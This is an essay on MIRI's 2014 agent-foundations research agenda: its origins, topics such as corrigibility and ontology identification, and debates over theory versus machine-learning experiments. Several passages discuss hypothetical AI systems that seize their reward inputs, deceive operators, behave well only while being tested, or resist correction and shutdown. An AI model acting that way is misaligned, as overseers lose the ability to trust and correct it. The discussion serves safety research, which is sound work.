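# Why MIRI's 2014 research agenda put formal theory of agents ahead of machine learning

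## The 2014 agenda and the organisation behind it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California. In 2014 its researchers worked on a single problem, which was how to make sure that AI systems far more capable than people would do what is good for people. In December of that year, two of them, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, published a technical research agenda that listed open problems and gave reasons for working on them. Most of the problems were theoretical, such as how an ideal agent should make decisions, how it should reason about things it has not had time to work out, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The agenda included very little work on the machine learning systems of the day, which learned from data and were the predecessors of the AI systems of the 2020s.

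*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) is about systems that did not exist yet. It takes the term superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it for a system smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Soares and Fallenstein expected such a system to be dangerous by default. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a superintelligence with almost any goal would have a reason to take the resources that people now use. It would also have a reason to deceive its operators and to resist anyone who tried to change it. The agenda covers what people would need to understand before they could build an aligned system, which Soares and Fallenstein defined as a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals.

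### From outreach to mathematics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a largely self-taught AI theorist, founded the organisation in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI* (2015), a profile for general readers, its first aim was to bring artificial intelligence about sooner. Yudkowsky then came to think that giving an AI human values would be very hard, even compared with building one. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, he was the whole organisation until 2004, and from 2006 to early 2013 most of the effort went into outreach, above all a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit.

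In December 2012 Singularity University acquired the conference, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people wouldn't confuse the two organisations. When MIRI (2013) announced the new name the following January, it added that researchers had warned against names that sounded narrow or "partisan".

MIRI's change of work mattered more than its change of name. In April 2013 MIRI (2013) explained that it would do less outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", by which it meant a stably self-improving AI with humane values. This was partly for practical reasons. More prestigious institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had taken up outreach. Research on strategy (how AI will develop, and what to do about it) was hard to buy because few people could do it well. Philosophical questions, such as what human values would become on reflection, were still too confused to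 state precisely. But a precisely stated mathematical problem can interest any mathematician with the right background, even one who does not care about AI risk. For example, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog.

MIRI compared exposition, strategy, philosophy and mathematics, and did not consider experiments on learning systems. Its preference for formal work predates the agenda by some twenty months and rested partly on what a small organisation could hire people to do. MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, gave further reasons in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*. He thought somebody had to start making technical progress, since no one else would, and he expected certain insights about strategy to come only from doing the technical work.

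In 2013 MIRI held five workshops with a total of 35 researchers and wrote up four open problems. These concerned decision-making by an agent whose choice is the output of a fixed algorithm, agents that rewrite themselves, cooperation between programs that can read each other's code, and learning by an agent that is part of the world it learns about. All four reappear in the 2014 agenda, so Soares and Fallenstein were largely organising an existing research programme.

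At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time employees, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher among them. Soares and Fallenstein joined in April 2014. Soares, a former software engineer, had reached the necessary level in mathematics by studying textbooks from MIRI's list of recommended courses. According to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), the organisation raised $1,237,557 in contributions that year, held only one workshop, and had four full-time researchers by March 2015. The same review gives the main motive for the agenda, which was that MIRI had research problems but hardly anyone to work on them, and wanted newcomers to be able to learn the material. The agenda is therefore partly a recruiting document, which helps to explain its emphasis on problems that a reader could start on at once.

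### Two titles for one report

MIRI released the agenda on 23 December 2014 as technical report 2014-8. MIRI's release note, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, lists six supporting papers, one for each research topic. MIRI's list of its 2014 output includes only two of them, on decision theory and on corrigibility (a corrigible agent does not resist or manipulate attempts to correct it or shut it down). The paper on world-models came out on 22 January 2015 (MIRI, *New report*, 2015).

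The report was later retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and Springer published it under that title in the 2017 anthology *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*. In July 2016, MIRI explained that it was about to pursue another agenda in parallel, on advanced machine learning systems (Taylor et al., 2016), and wanted readers to be able to tell the two apart. The old title described a purpose that both agendas shared, so the new one used a term specific to the first, "agent foundations", which became the usual name for this kind of research. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) kept the old report number in the revised version but rewrote some passages and moved others.

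### Three challenges and six topics

Soares and Fallenstein derive six research topics from three challenges. People must be able to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it, and they must be able to specify beneficial goals. The agent must also cooperate with its programmers while they correct it, because the first version will certainly contain mistakes.

| Heading in the agenda | Topic | Question |
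|---|---|---|
| Highly reliable agent design | Realistic world-models | What does it mean to learn about a world, and act well in it, for an agent that is part of that world? |
| Highly reliable agent design | Decision theory | Given a world and a set of preferences, what makes one available action better than another? |
| Highly reliable agent design | Logical uncertainty | How should an agent reason about what follows from facts it already knows, when working it out takes too long? |
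| Highly reliable agent design | Vingean reflection | How can an agent reason reliably about a more capable agent, whose actions it cannot work out in advance? |
| Error tolerance | Corrigibility | What sort of reasoning would lead an agent to accept correction and shutdown? |
| Value specification | Value learning | How can a system learn the goals that its makers intend? |

Four of the six topics fall under highly reliable agent design, meaning theory that would let designers trust how an agent reasons and decides, whatever its goal. Soares and Fallenstein gave it the most space because they thought it had more questions on which people could make progress at the time than either of their other two challenges. Value specification has its own section, called "The Value Learning Problem" in the original text, because an agent that reasons flawlessly towards a bad goal will achieve that goal.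 Readers who know MIRI mainly for decision theory sometimes miss this part of the agenda.

### Agents, utilities and two ideal reasoners

In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. It may be a person, a program or, at a stretch, a thermostat. To reason about agents mathematically, one needs to write the goal down, usually as a utility function. This assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent prefers.

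Actions rarely have certain outcomes, so the agent weighs each number by its probability. The result is the expected utility of an action:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(o) is the outcome's utility. Suppose a delivery robot values arriving on time at 10, arriving late at 0 and crashing at −100. On the short road it arrives on time in 90% of cases, arrives late in 8% and crashes in 2%, so the expected utility is 9 + 0 − 2 = 7. On the long road it arrives on time in 80% of cases and late in the rest, so the expected utility is 8. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the long road. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published axioms for expected utility in 1944, and the founders of AI built on the same notion of rationality. According to *Artificial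 Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, they came to consider a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions could be expected to achieve its objectives.

Soares and Fallenstein think the formula leaves open theoretical as well as engineering questions about what an intelligent machine should do. It does not specify which possible worlds the agent should consider, how probable it should take each to be before it has seen anything, or how to score the agent's performance in any of them. Soares and Fallenstein look at two earlier attempts to fill these gaps.

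Ray Solomonoff made the first in 1964. In his set-up, a predictor sees one binary digit at a time and must guess the next. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing the digits. Each program's starting weight halves with every extra digit of its length, so a program ten digits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. After each digit, the predictor drops every program that got it wrong and forecasts the next digit by a weighted vote of the rest. After a long run of 010101, "alternate for ever" and "alternate a million times, then print only ones" both survive, but the first is shorter, so its forecast outweighs the other's. This procedure, called Solomonoff induction, answers all three questions: the possible worlds are the programs, simpler ones are more likely, and the score is success at predicting.

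No real computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because it would have to consider every program. Soares and Fallenstein accept this, since they want a definition of the problem before a practical method. They object that the predictor sits outside the world it predicts, and that nothing passes between the two except the stream of digits. A real machine runs on chips that are part of its environment, so, as Soares writes in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, the agent must reason about an environment that is larger than itself and contains it. Solomonoff's predictor cannot do this correctly. Its hypotheses are all programs that a computer could run, and it is not such a program itself, so none of them contains it. The agenda calls the missing theory naturalized induction. Such a theory would have to specify which environments contain a given agent, and what makes one of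 those environments simpler than another.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, extends Solomonoff's method of prediction to choosing actions. On each turn the agent receives an input, which includes a numerical reward, and produces an output that affects what the environment does next. AIXI considers every program that fits the history so far, weights them by simplicity as Solomonoff did, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Shane Legg and Hutter later used the same set-up to define a general measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by how much reward it can collect across all computable environments. Soares and Fallenstein consider the measure the right type of thing, a formal standard for how well an agent would do.

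AIXI has the same problem as Solomonoff induction, since the agent is still outside its world. A second problem is that its reward depends on what it observes, which may differ from what its makers care about. For example, an agent rewarded whenever a thermometer reads 20 degrees can either heat the room or warm the thermometer's bulb. Soares and Fallenstein expect agents that score highly on Legg and Hutter's measure to seize control of their own inputs. They argue that punishing the attempt would not help much, because a capable agent would then have a reason to keep its programmers content until it was strong enough to stop caring about punishment.

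The obvious fix is to score the state of the world instead of the observations, but this raises a different problem. Suppose the goal is to have as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined exactly as an arrangement of carbon atoms. The agent's model of the world is a program it has inferred from its data, and a person or procedure has to find the carbon atoms in that program. If the program simulates atoms, the search may be feasible. If the agent has discovered that quantum physics predicts its data better, its model may contain nothing that matches the goal's definition of an atom, and it is unclear what the agent should then pursue. Soares and Fallenstein call this the ontology identification problem, where an ontology is the list of things that exist according to a description of the world. The problem arises even for a simple, precise goal like this one, so it is not just a result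 of human values being vague.

### Machine learning as it looked in 2014

In all these constructions the goal is an explicit formula. In machine learning, by contrast, designers choose a flexible program with many adjustable numbers and a measure of how wrong its answers are. They train it by running it on examples and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to reduce the errors, so nobody writes the rule that the finished system follows. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of recognising cats in photographs. Writing a rule for this by hand is implausibly hard, but it is quite possible to specify a system that learns to do it.

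That was close to the state of the art. Neural networks had become much better at labelling photographs since 2012, and researchers at DeepMind had trained networks to play simple Atari video games from the pixels. Each network did only the job it was trained for. Soares and Fallenstein remarked that people could still correct a modern AI system by shutting it down and changing its code, and they described superintelligence as "still firmly in the domain of futurism". On its web page for the agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI says it works on basic concepts and theory because little is known about how superintelligent systems would be designed. In MIRI's view, a cat classifier was poor evidence about a machine that could plan, whereas a general theory of agents at least did not depend on guessing the design.

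## The argument that theory had to come before practical systems

MIRI's doubts about the machine learning of 2014 explain why its researchers did not spend their time on cat classifiers. They do not explain why anyone should work out a theory before there is a system to apply it to. Engineers often build first and explain afterwards, and Soares and Fallenstein admit that application has come before theory in many cases. They think AI systems smarter than people have to be an exception, for reasons that go roughly like this:

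1. The stakes are very high. If a smarter-than-human system is not aligned and does something its makers did not predict, the damage could be catastrophic.
2. A capable search process finds solutions that its designers did not foresee, and a more capable one will find stranger solutions.
3. So good test results are not enough, even from extensive tests, if the only reason to expect the same behaviour outside the tests is a gut feeling.
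4. So designers also need a formal account, one precise enough for mathematics, of why the system will behave well in use.
5. Half of that account is an exact statement of the problem that the system has to solve. People can work on this half before any such system exists. The other half, which explains why a particular system should solve that problem, has to wait for the system.

In July 2015 Soares published a longer defence of the argument, *MIRI's Approach*, in which he calls extensive testing of such a machine "essential, but not sufficient". The rest of the argument depends on the first premise, because if people could find and repair a flaw after launch with little harm or difficulty, ordinary trial and error would be enough, as it is for most software.

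It is less clear how strongly Soares and Fallenstein meant the fourth step. In December 2014, the agenda's introduction called a theoretical understanding of why people could trust the system "necessary". The revised version calls a formal understanding only "important", but it still says that where mistakes can kill people, it is "crucial that certain theoretical insights come first".

### The oscillator that was a radio

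In this argument, a search process is any procedure that tries many candidates and keeps the ones that score well. Examples include training a neural network and running an evolutionary algorithm, which scores a set of designs, makes new ones by mixing and altering the best, and repeats this for many generations. Soares and Fallenstein support the claim that search processes surprise their designers with a single experiment with an evolutionary algorithm, described in Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002).

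Paul Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor and a resistor, but Layzell wanted to avoid large capacitors because they are hard to put on a chip. He gave the algorithm ten transistors and a board of computer-controlled switches that could connect them in any combination. The computer built each candidate as a real circuit on the board, sampled its output for two milliseconds and scored it.

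At first he rewarded only oscillation, but this failed because randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate. So he gave points for any strong output signal, even noise, to give the algorithm something to improve on.

Ten of the twenty runs produced true oscillators within 1% of the target rate. Some other circuits also scored well, but when Layzell checked them with an oscilloscope, their signals were weak and their frequency was unstable. They appeared to be amplifying radio waves from computers in the same laboratory, and those waves happened to stay steady for the two milliseconds of the test. The printed tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

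Soares writes in *MIRI's Approach* that the algorithm avoided the board's "built-in capacitors", but Layzell had not supplied any, since the purpose of the experiment was to do without them. The short version in the agenda does not contain this mistake, and Soares's point does not depend on it.

Bird and Layzell report other cases that also support the argument. Some of the evolved oscillators worked until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had come to depend on the oscilloscope Layzell used to measure them, and stopped working when he disconnected it. When he swapped the transistors in a working oscillator for nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30%.

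These results are good evidence that a search process will use whatever is available, whether or not its designer thought of it. Bird and Layzell conclude, and Soares and Fallenstein agree, that a search run in simulation can't exploit features the simulation's writers left out because they considered them irrelevant. If Layzell had run his search on a simulated board without radio waves, the radios would never have appeared, and he would have had no warning that they could.

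The experiment is weaker evidence that testing is not enough. Layzell discovered the radios by testing them with an oscilloscope, and nobody was harmed. The failure of his scoring method is a reason to distrust the score used to select a system, and to distrust tests in a simplified model. The claim that even extensive real-world testing would miss a dangerous flaw needs a further reason, such as the possibility that a system behaves differently when it is being tested.

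It is even weaker as evidence for a formal statement of the problem, the part that people can work on in advance. Layzell knew exactly what an oscillator is but could not explain why his circuits worked, and Soares and Fallenstein agree that this explanation has to wait. Bird and Layzell found even the successful circuits hard to explain. Their simulation included all the stray capacitance they expected to find in the physical circuit, but the simulated circuits failed to oscillate. They also point out that if designers constrain a search so that they can understand the results, they give up the unconventional designs that were the reason for using it.

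When Soares posted *MIRI's Approach* (2015) on LessWrong, one reader asked whether there were any examples besides the oscillator, since MIRI cited it so often. Soares replied that it was the first one that came to his mind, that he had written all the texts in which it appeared, and that he could name two others. In one of them, a researcher named Thompson had evolved a circuit that could tell two tones apart without any of the timing components an engineer would use, apparently by exploiting a subtle electrical property of the chip. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, remarked that always citing a single example makes it look like an isolated case.

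### What chess shows about theory

Soares and Fallenstein use chess to show the value of stating the problem exactly. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine exhibited by its owner, Maelzel. Poe correctly concluded that there was a person inside, but he began by arguing that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can carry out the steps in Charles Babbage's calculating machine because each follows necessarily from the one before. He thought this was not true of chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board, and even if one player's move did, the opponent's would not.

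Poe reasoned well but lacked a concept that Claude Shannon supplied in 1950, when he described how a computer could play perfect chess. The computer lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until every line of play has ended. It then works backwards from the ends of this tree of possible games. Suppose White can choose between two moves. After the first, Black has one reply that wins for Black and another that draws, so White should count that move as a loss. After the second, Black can do no better than draw, so White should count it as a draw and play it. Repeating this step back to the opening gives the best move in every position.

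No computer can build the whole game tree for chess. Practical programs look some way ahead and then estimate who is winning, for example by counting the pieces. Someone who knows about the tree understands that this estimate approximates the result the full calculation would give, and can ask how far off it is likely to be. Soares and Fallenstein argue that without the concepts of trees and backtracking it would be quite difficult to justify confidence in any such rule of thumb. They wanted to provide the same kind of foundation for general intelligence. By Soares's count, forty-six years passed between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, so he was not promising quick results.

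Chess is one case in which theory came first and helped, but it does not show that theory had to come first. Soares did not think this was the only possible order. When he announced the agenda online, a reader asked what chess had to do with general intelligence. In the exchange that followed, Soares said he was sure somebody could develop a very strong chess program with an evolutionary algorithm, much as nature had produced the brain, but he did not expect this to be the shortest or safest way.

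Safety is the remaining reason to say that theory "must" come first, and we can learn little about safety from chess, because a bad chess program only loses games. Chess also has complete rules and an agreed definition of winning, so Shannon could start from a well-defined problem. General intelligence has neither, and Soares and Fallenstein were still looking for an exact statement of the problem.

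The same reader thought bridges and aircraft were better comparisons. Engineers knew the basic laws of physics, but materials and air behave in ways too complicated to work out from those laws alone, so they had to experiment as they went. Soares replied that one should still understand the relevant physics before trying to build the Golden Gate Bridge or a Boeing 747. He agreed that experiments are necessary both before the theory, to find out which questions to ask, and after it, to deal with complications. His position was much milder than a rule that theory comes first. He did not think the AI systems of 2014 were close enough to general intelligence for experiments on them to have a high chance of being useful later.

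Soares adds more precedents in *MIRI's Approach*. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed a theory of computation that proved useful once there were computers. Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability theory its formal foundations after philosophers and mathematicians had spent centuries reasoning themselves into paradoxes about uncertainty. Soares infers that people are bad at predicting technology but fairly good at laying theoretical foundations for it decades ahead.

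Turing and Church are the better precedent for putting theory first, since they wrote before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Gamblers and insurers had used probabilities for centuries before Kolmogorov wrote his axioms. Soares also lists only successes, and without knowing roughly how often people have tried to lay foundations for a future technology and produced nothing useful, readers cannot judge MIRI's odds from his list.

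Soares's argument about probability theory itself is more persuasive. He concedes that researchers could have got quite far with neural networks without it, but they would have had no way to see where their systems must fail. Suppose a system starts by giving some hypothesis a probability of zero. The rule for learning from evidence multiplies that probability by a factor that depends on how well the hypothesis predicts the data, so the probability stays at zero whatever the system sees. Someone who knows the theory can look for zeros before switching the system on, while someone who only runs tests will find the problem only if a test happens to need the missing hypothesis. This is a reason to have the theory before relying on a system, even if the system was built first, and the fourth premise requires only that.

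### A Jupiter-sized computer told to make diamond

Soares explains in the essay how MIRI decided which theory was missing. MIRI's researchers asked what they would still be unable to do if the task of building a beneficial AI were far simpler. They then left out some of the resulting problems, such as those that other researchers were likely to solve anyway.

One way to simplify a task is to assume unlimited computing power. Soares thinks this assumption divides the open problems in AI into those that people already know how to solve in principle and those they would not know how to solve on any computer. He considers deep learning a powerful tool for the first kind, and he wanted MIRI to work on the second.

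Answering questions about pictures is a problem that programmers can solve in principle, given enough computing power. Imagine an indestructible box that displays a picture and a question about it, waits for an answer and gives a score. A programmer could use a limited version of AIXI, which would treat every computer program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box and pick the answers that these hypotheses predict will score highest. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the highest-scoring plan is probably to break it open and change the score.

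Soares then changes the goal to the agenda's own example, making as much diamond as possible. He asks how one should program a computer the size of Jupiter to do this, given access to the internet, robotic factories and laboratories. There are no restrictions on how it makes the diamond or what it takes apart to get the carbon.

It would have to model the world, predict what would happen under each plan, and rank the predicted futures by how much diamond they contain. To model the world, it could again search through all computer programs for those that fit its observations. But this method can only run each program and check which sensor readings come out. It has no access to anything the program represents inside. The outputs were enough for the box, because the score was one of them.

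Suppose two programs predict exactly the same camera images. In one, the camera faces a warehouse full of diamond, and in the other it faces a photograph of that warehouse. A computer that looks only at the programs' outputs will rate the two futures equally good, because the outputs don't include the amount of diamond. To prefer the real diamond, it has to look inside each program, find whatever represents carbon atoms and the bonds between them, and count. In Soares's terms, it needs world-models that it can inspect, and he writes that nobody knew how to build these even with unlimited computing power.

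A programmer could build a world-model with a labelled place for carbon atoms, but the label would disappear as soon as the program switched to a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons. This is the ontology identification problem. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to find the things a goal refers to in a given world-model, and which kinds of world-model make this possible.

People seem to start with rocks and other people and later learn that these consist of atoms, which consist of smaller things, without ever being certain that they have found the most basic level. They go on caring about the same rocks and people throughout. Soares knew of no algorithm that worked this way. He thought that one would also help with practical systems, because it might be easier to scale down to real computers than Solomonoff's method.

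Soares discusses an obvious way around the problem in a footnote. A human supervisor could press a button whenever the machine does something useful for making diamond, and the programmers could have the machine maximise button presses. They can pick out the button in the world-model by hand, which is much easier than picking out carbon. Soares objects that this does not account for a machine that has to work out by itself how to reach a goal, and that one cannot always reduce good behaviour in a highly intelligent system to pleasing a much less intelligent supervisor.

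The example shows convincingly that something was missing in 2015, but it is less convincing about what to do next. Soares writes that if programmers cannot say how they would solve a problem with an arbitrarily large computer, they are probably not ready to write a practical program for it. When the agenda came out, he had made the related point that a solution without limits on computing power is strictly easier to find than a practical one. In a sense this is bound to be true, because any program that runs on a laptop would also run on an arbitrarily large computer. So as long as nobody has the unlimited solution, nobody has the practical one either. But that doesn't mean people should look for the unlimited solution first, because anyone who found a practical program by experiment would have both.

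Sotala objected to the diamond example itself. He suspected that the problem came from picturing intelligence as something like AIXI, which has the resources to replace every high-level description of the world with a single true model at the lowest level. A real system would lack those resources, so it would keep several models and switch between them, using the detailed ones only when the extra precision justified the computing time. The question of what happens when the true model turns out to contain no carbon atoms would then not arise. Designers would need to ensure that the system connects the right arrangement of particles in its detailed model to the concept of carbon in its everyday one, and keeps judging outcomes by that concept.

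Sotala added that anyone who wanted to build a generally intelligent system would have to solve this version of the problem anyway, and that experiments in machine learning were the best way to do it. If he was right, ontology identification was a real problem but a poor research topic for MIRI, because other people would solve it for their own reasons. Soares did not reply to this comment.

### Testing systems while they are still weak

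The most direct challenge to this order of work came from a reader as soon as the agenda was out. He doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced machine intelligence existed, and thought the two would have to develop together. In his experience, even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares agreed about the value of a prototype, but wrote that there was none, that there might not be one for some time, and that it seemed imprudent to neglect safety until then. He added that people could work out solutions that assume unlimited computing power without a prototype. This is a good reason to put theory first, but only until there is a prototype to experiment on.

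The reader also questioned whether there was anything for a theory to describe. He argued that the human mind is a changing mass of learned rules of thumb, and that it doesn't approximate an ideal procedure the way a chess program approximates a full search of Shannon's tree. Soares accepted much of this as a description of people. He thought somebody might well produce general intelligence by adding rules of thumb until it worked, but that a system built this way would be much more likely to be dangerous. He was recommending that AI be built from theory, not predicting that it would be, and the recommendation could only matter if the people building AI followed it.

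In the longest criticism under Soares's essay, Jacob Cannell asked why people should not test for safety long before a system was superintelligent. He imagined developers starting with a hundred childlike AIs, keeping the safest designs, making them larger and more intelligent, and selecting again. Soares endorsed another commenter's answer that such tests help only if a safety property can be stated so that a guarantee obtained for a small system still holds when the system has more resources. Cannell replied that developers could check this by experiment as they scaled the systems up, and that nobody could guarantee the safety of future human generations either.

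The commenter whom Soares endorsed favoured theory, but he had in mind the existing mathematics of machine learning rather than MIRI's theory. That mathematics can show that, given enough examples, a system's error rate will with high probability stay below a chosen limit. He expected similar guarantees for advanced learning systems to be quite feasible. Someone else objected that this mathematics covered only learning from labelled examples and ignored how learning unfolds over time. People could therefore accept all five premises and still disagree about which theory to work on.

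A commenter called Manfred gave a reason why Cannell's tests might fail. As long as people can delete an AI, behaving well is a good plan for almost any goal it might have. Good behaviour is then weak evidence about the goal, and more tests of the same sort add little. Passing a test multiplies the odds that a system is well-meaning by the probability that a well-meaning system passes, divided by the probability that a pretender passes. If both always pass, this factor is one, and even a hundred tests leave the odds unchanged. Manfred also had a second worry, which did not involve pretence. A weak system that wants stamps can only buy them, while a stronger one has options it never had when it was weak, so its earlier conduct is little guide to how it would choose among them.

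Cannell proposed running the tests in a simulated world, where the AI would not know that it had makers. He pointed to DeepMind's Atari-playing program, which had never discovered that it was in a video game. Manfred thought this would work for self-driving cars, but he expected any difference between the simulation and reality to cause trouble with a much more intelligent system, which would learn about the things the simulation left out and might then act quite differently. Bird and Layzell had found something similar with far simpler circuits. None of this proves that testing must fail, but the risk that a system behaves well because it is being tested supports the third premise better than anything in the agenda's own example.

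Cannell also complained that MIRI was looking for exact answers in a field that had none. He compared machine learning to computer graphics, in which everything is an approximation and people judge new techniques by trying them. Soares denied that he expected exact solutions. He wrote that even AIXI only makes ever better guesses, and that he would gladly accept an answer full of statistics. He also doubted that approximation meant giving up on theory. In the 1970s, "expert systems" reasoned from databases of logical statements using many improvised rules, and their programmers could have said that the subject was too messy for anything better. Then Judea Pearl and others worked out a formal way to represent which uncertain facts depend on which, and many of the improvised rules became obsolete.

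Cannell disputed this history, recalling that Pearl's methods quickly replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis. He remembered improvised systems continuing to dominate robotics, computer vision and speech recognition for decades, until neural networks began to replace them. Neither man offered evidence beyond his own memory. If Cannell was right, the episode supports his side, because the technique that finally won in most areas had the less complete theory.

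In the same comment as his point about expert systems, Soares had asked Cannell to imagine meeting a programmer from the future who knew how to build a general AI, and asking how it models the world. Soares strongly expected the programmer to walk them through an algorithm. The alternative he gave was that the programmer did not know either and had just trained a big neural network for a long time. Cannell predicted neural networks, but expected their programmers to know in detail what each circuit was doing. Soares's alternative is closer to what developers of large neural networks could have told him in the 2020s.

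## The four tests used to choose research problems

Someone can agree that theory should come before practical systems and still not know which theory to work on. Soares and Fallenstein chose their topics with four tests. A problem had to be:

- tractable, meaning that it is concrete and people can make progress on it immediately;
- uncrowded, meaning that few people are working on it and ordinary AI research may not solve it;
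- focused, meaning that a solution would help people design aligned systems in particular, rather than intelligent systems in general;
- unsafe to delegate to the AI systems that people will have built on the way to superintelligence.

The tests don't measure importance, so a topic can fail them and still matter a great deal. Soares and Fallenstein were looking for places where a few more researchers would make a difference. They call program verification (mathematically proving that a program meets its specification) "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs, but they left it out, mainly because an active community was already studying it.

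The tractability test excluded the most work. Soares and Fallenstein expected that aligning real smarter-than-human systems would eventually take great effort, but they thought most of that work was difficult or impossible to begin without a working design. So they kept to problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would face, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred.

The last two rows of this table are inferences, because Soares and Fallenstein do not discuss those topics as candidates.

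| Research | Outcome | Deciding test | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program verification | Left out | Already crowded | Stated |
| Computer vision and language processing | Left out | Safe to delegate | Stated |
| Aligning an actual smarter-than-human system | Postponed | Not yet tractable | Stated |
| Corrigibility | Kept | Unsafe to delegate | Stated |
| Decision theory and logical uncertainty | Kept | Uncrowded and unsafe to delegate; focus disputed | Stated |
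| Machine learning engineering | Left out | Crowded, unfocused and probably safe to delegate | Inferred |
| Safety research on learned systems | Mostly left out | Not tractable, if future AI will be very different | Inferred |

### Which test kept machine learning out

Machine learning engineering, the work of making learned systems more accurate or more general, was clearly tractable in 2014, but it would have failed the other three tests. Many people were doing it, it improves intelligent systems of every kind, and it is close to the work on vision and language that Soares and Fallenstein thought machines could take over. They come closest to mentioning it when they explain the test of focus by contrasting the large effort on AI capabilities with the small effort on alignment.

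In 2014, few people were researching how to make learned systems safe. This research is about alignment, and nothing in the agenda suggests that it would be easier to delegate than corrigibility. Of the four tests, only tractability could exclude it, and only when combined with Soares's prediction that experiments on the systems of 2014 would probably be of little use later.

That happened at MIRI within two years. In 2016 MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor began leading the second agenda, on advanced machine learning systems. The talk that introduced it, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), starts from the idea that future general AI may plausibly share many qualities with present-day machine learning. When MIRI (2016) took questions online that October, someone asked why an organisation that looked for neglected work was moving into machine learning. Taylor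 answered that the topics she had chosen were "currently quite neglected". She also argued from tractability, saying that machine learning systems are easy to think about because they are concrete. Soares attributed the new agenda to new researchers who had brought their own views of the problem, not to a change of strategy.

Taylor also explained in that session that MIRI, unlike most AI researchers, typically asked how to reach some outcome if one already had a given capability, such as extremely powerful machine learning systems.

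MIRI also had a motive outside the four tests. According to MIRI's *Why AI Safety?*, it wanted to inspire AI techniques "more theoretically principled than current techniques", so that the developers of the first general reasoning machines could choose from designs that are easier to understand. This aim meant replacing the machine learning of the day, so studying it more closely would not have helped much.

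### Whether decision theory is really about safety

Soares and Fallenstein write that some people think decision theory and logical uncertainty sound like general AI theory, and would expect a safety agenda to spend more time on constraining AI systems or teaching them values. They accept much of this. We could learn something about intelligence in general from a good theory of logical uncertainty, and the designers of any agent could try to approximate an ideal decision theory.

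MIRI's researchers argue that a better theory of decision-making would help with aligned systems much more than with others. The original text says it would make aligned systems "drastically" easier to design, which the revised version changes to "markedly" easier. They argue that flawed theories may be good enough for building a smarter-than-human system, so developers who only want a capable system could do without a better one, but developers who want to know whether the system is safe would need it.

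This answer depends on the argument that safety needs theory first. A reader who doubts that argument has no other reason to think decision theory helps safety more than it helps capabilities. Some of the people MIRI most needed to persuade doubted it. MIRI reported in 2016 that Open Philanthropy's research advisers did not think logical uncertainty, decision theory or Vingean reflection were likely to be relevant to safety. MIRI also said that designs for alignable systems might show people how to build misaligned ones, in which case it would have to be more careful about sharing them.

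### Why people could not leave everything to machines

The delegation test identifies the problems that people have to solve before machines can help with the rest. Soares and Fallenstein expected machines to do much of the work of designing an aligned superintelligence. The idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine could improve itself goes back to a 1955 proposal for a summer research project at Dartmouth College, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that such improvements might lead to further ones in an "intelligence explosion". People would then need to build a first generally intelligent system that was reliable enough for them to trust its research, rather than specify an aligned superintelligence from scratch. That system could help to design smarter and safer ones.

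One test is whether a problem can safely be left to AI systems. Computer vision can, because a capable automated engineer could improve it even if its own vision was poor at first, and would have a motive to do so, since seeing well helps an agent reach almost any goal. But an agent with slightly wrong goals has a reason to stop people from correcting those goals, so nobody should rely on its advice about how to make agents accept correction.

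In the revised version, Soares and Fallenstein go further, writing that no AI problem can safely be delegated to a highly intelligent agent that has incentives to deceive its programmers. Read literally, this includes computer vision, because a deceptive agent could hide something in a vision system. People would then have to solve corrigibility before delegating anything, and could safely delegate vision only to an agent they already had reason to trust.

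MIRI gave a related reason in 2016. A system that had fully learned what people want would accept correction without any special design. The hard part is making a system accept correction while it is still learning and may have learned the wrong thing.

None of this explains why people should keep decision theory or logical uncertainty to themselves. An agent has a motive to reason well whatever its goals are, just as it has a motive to see well. For these topics, Soares and Fallenstein need another argument, which is that it is risky to hand over a crucial task before you understand exactly what the task is. They illustrate it with probability theory, which has a rule for revising a belief *h* in the light of evidence *e*:

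P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

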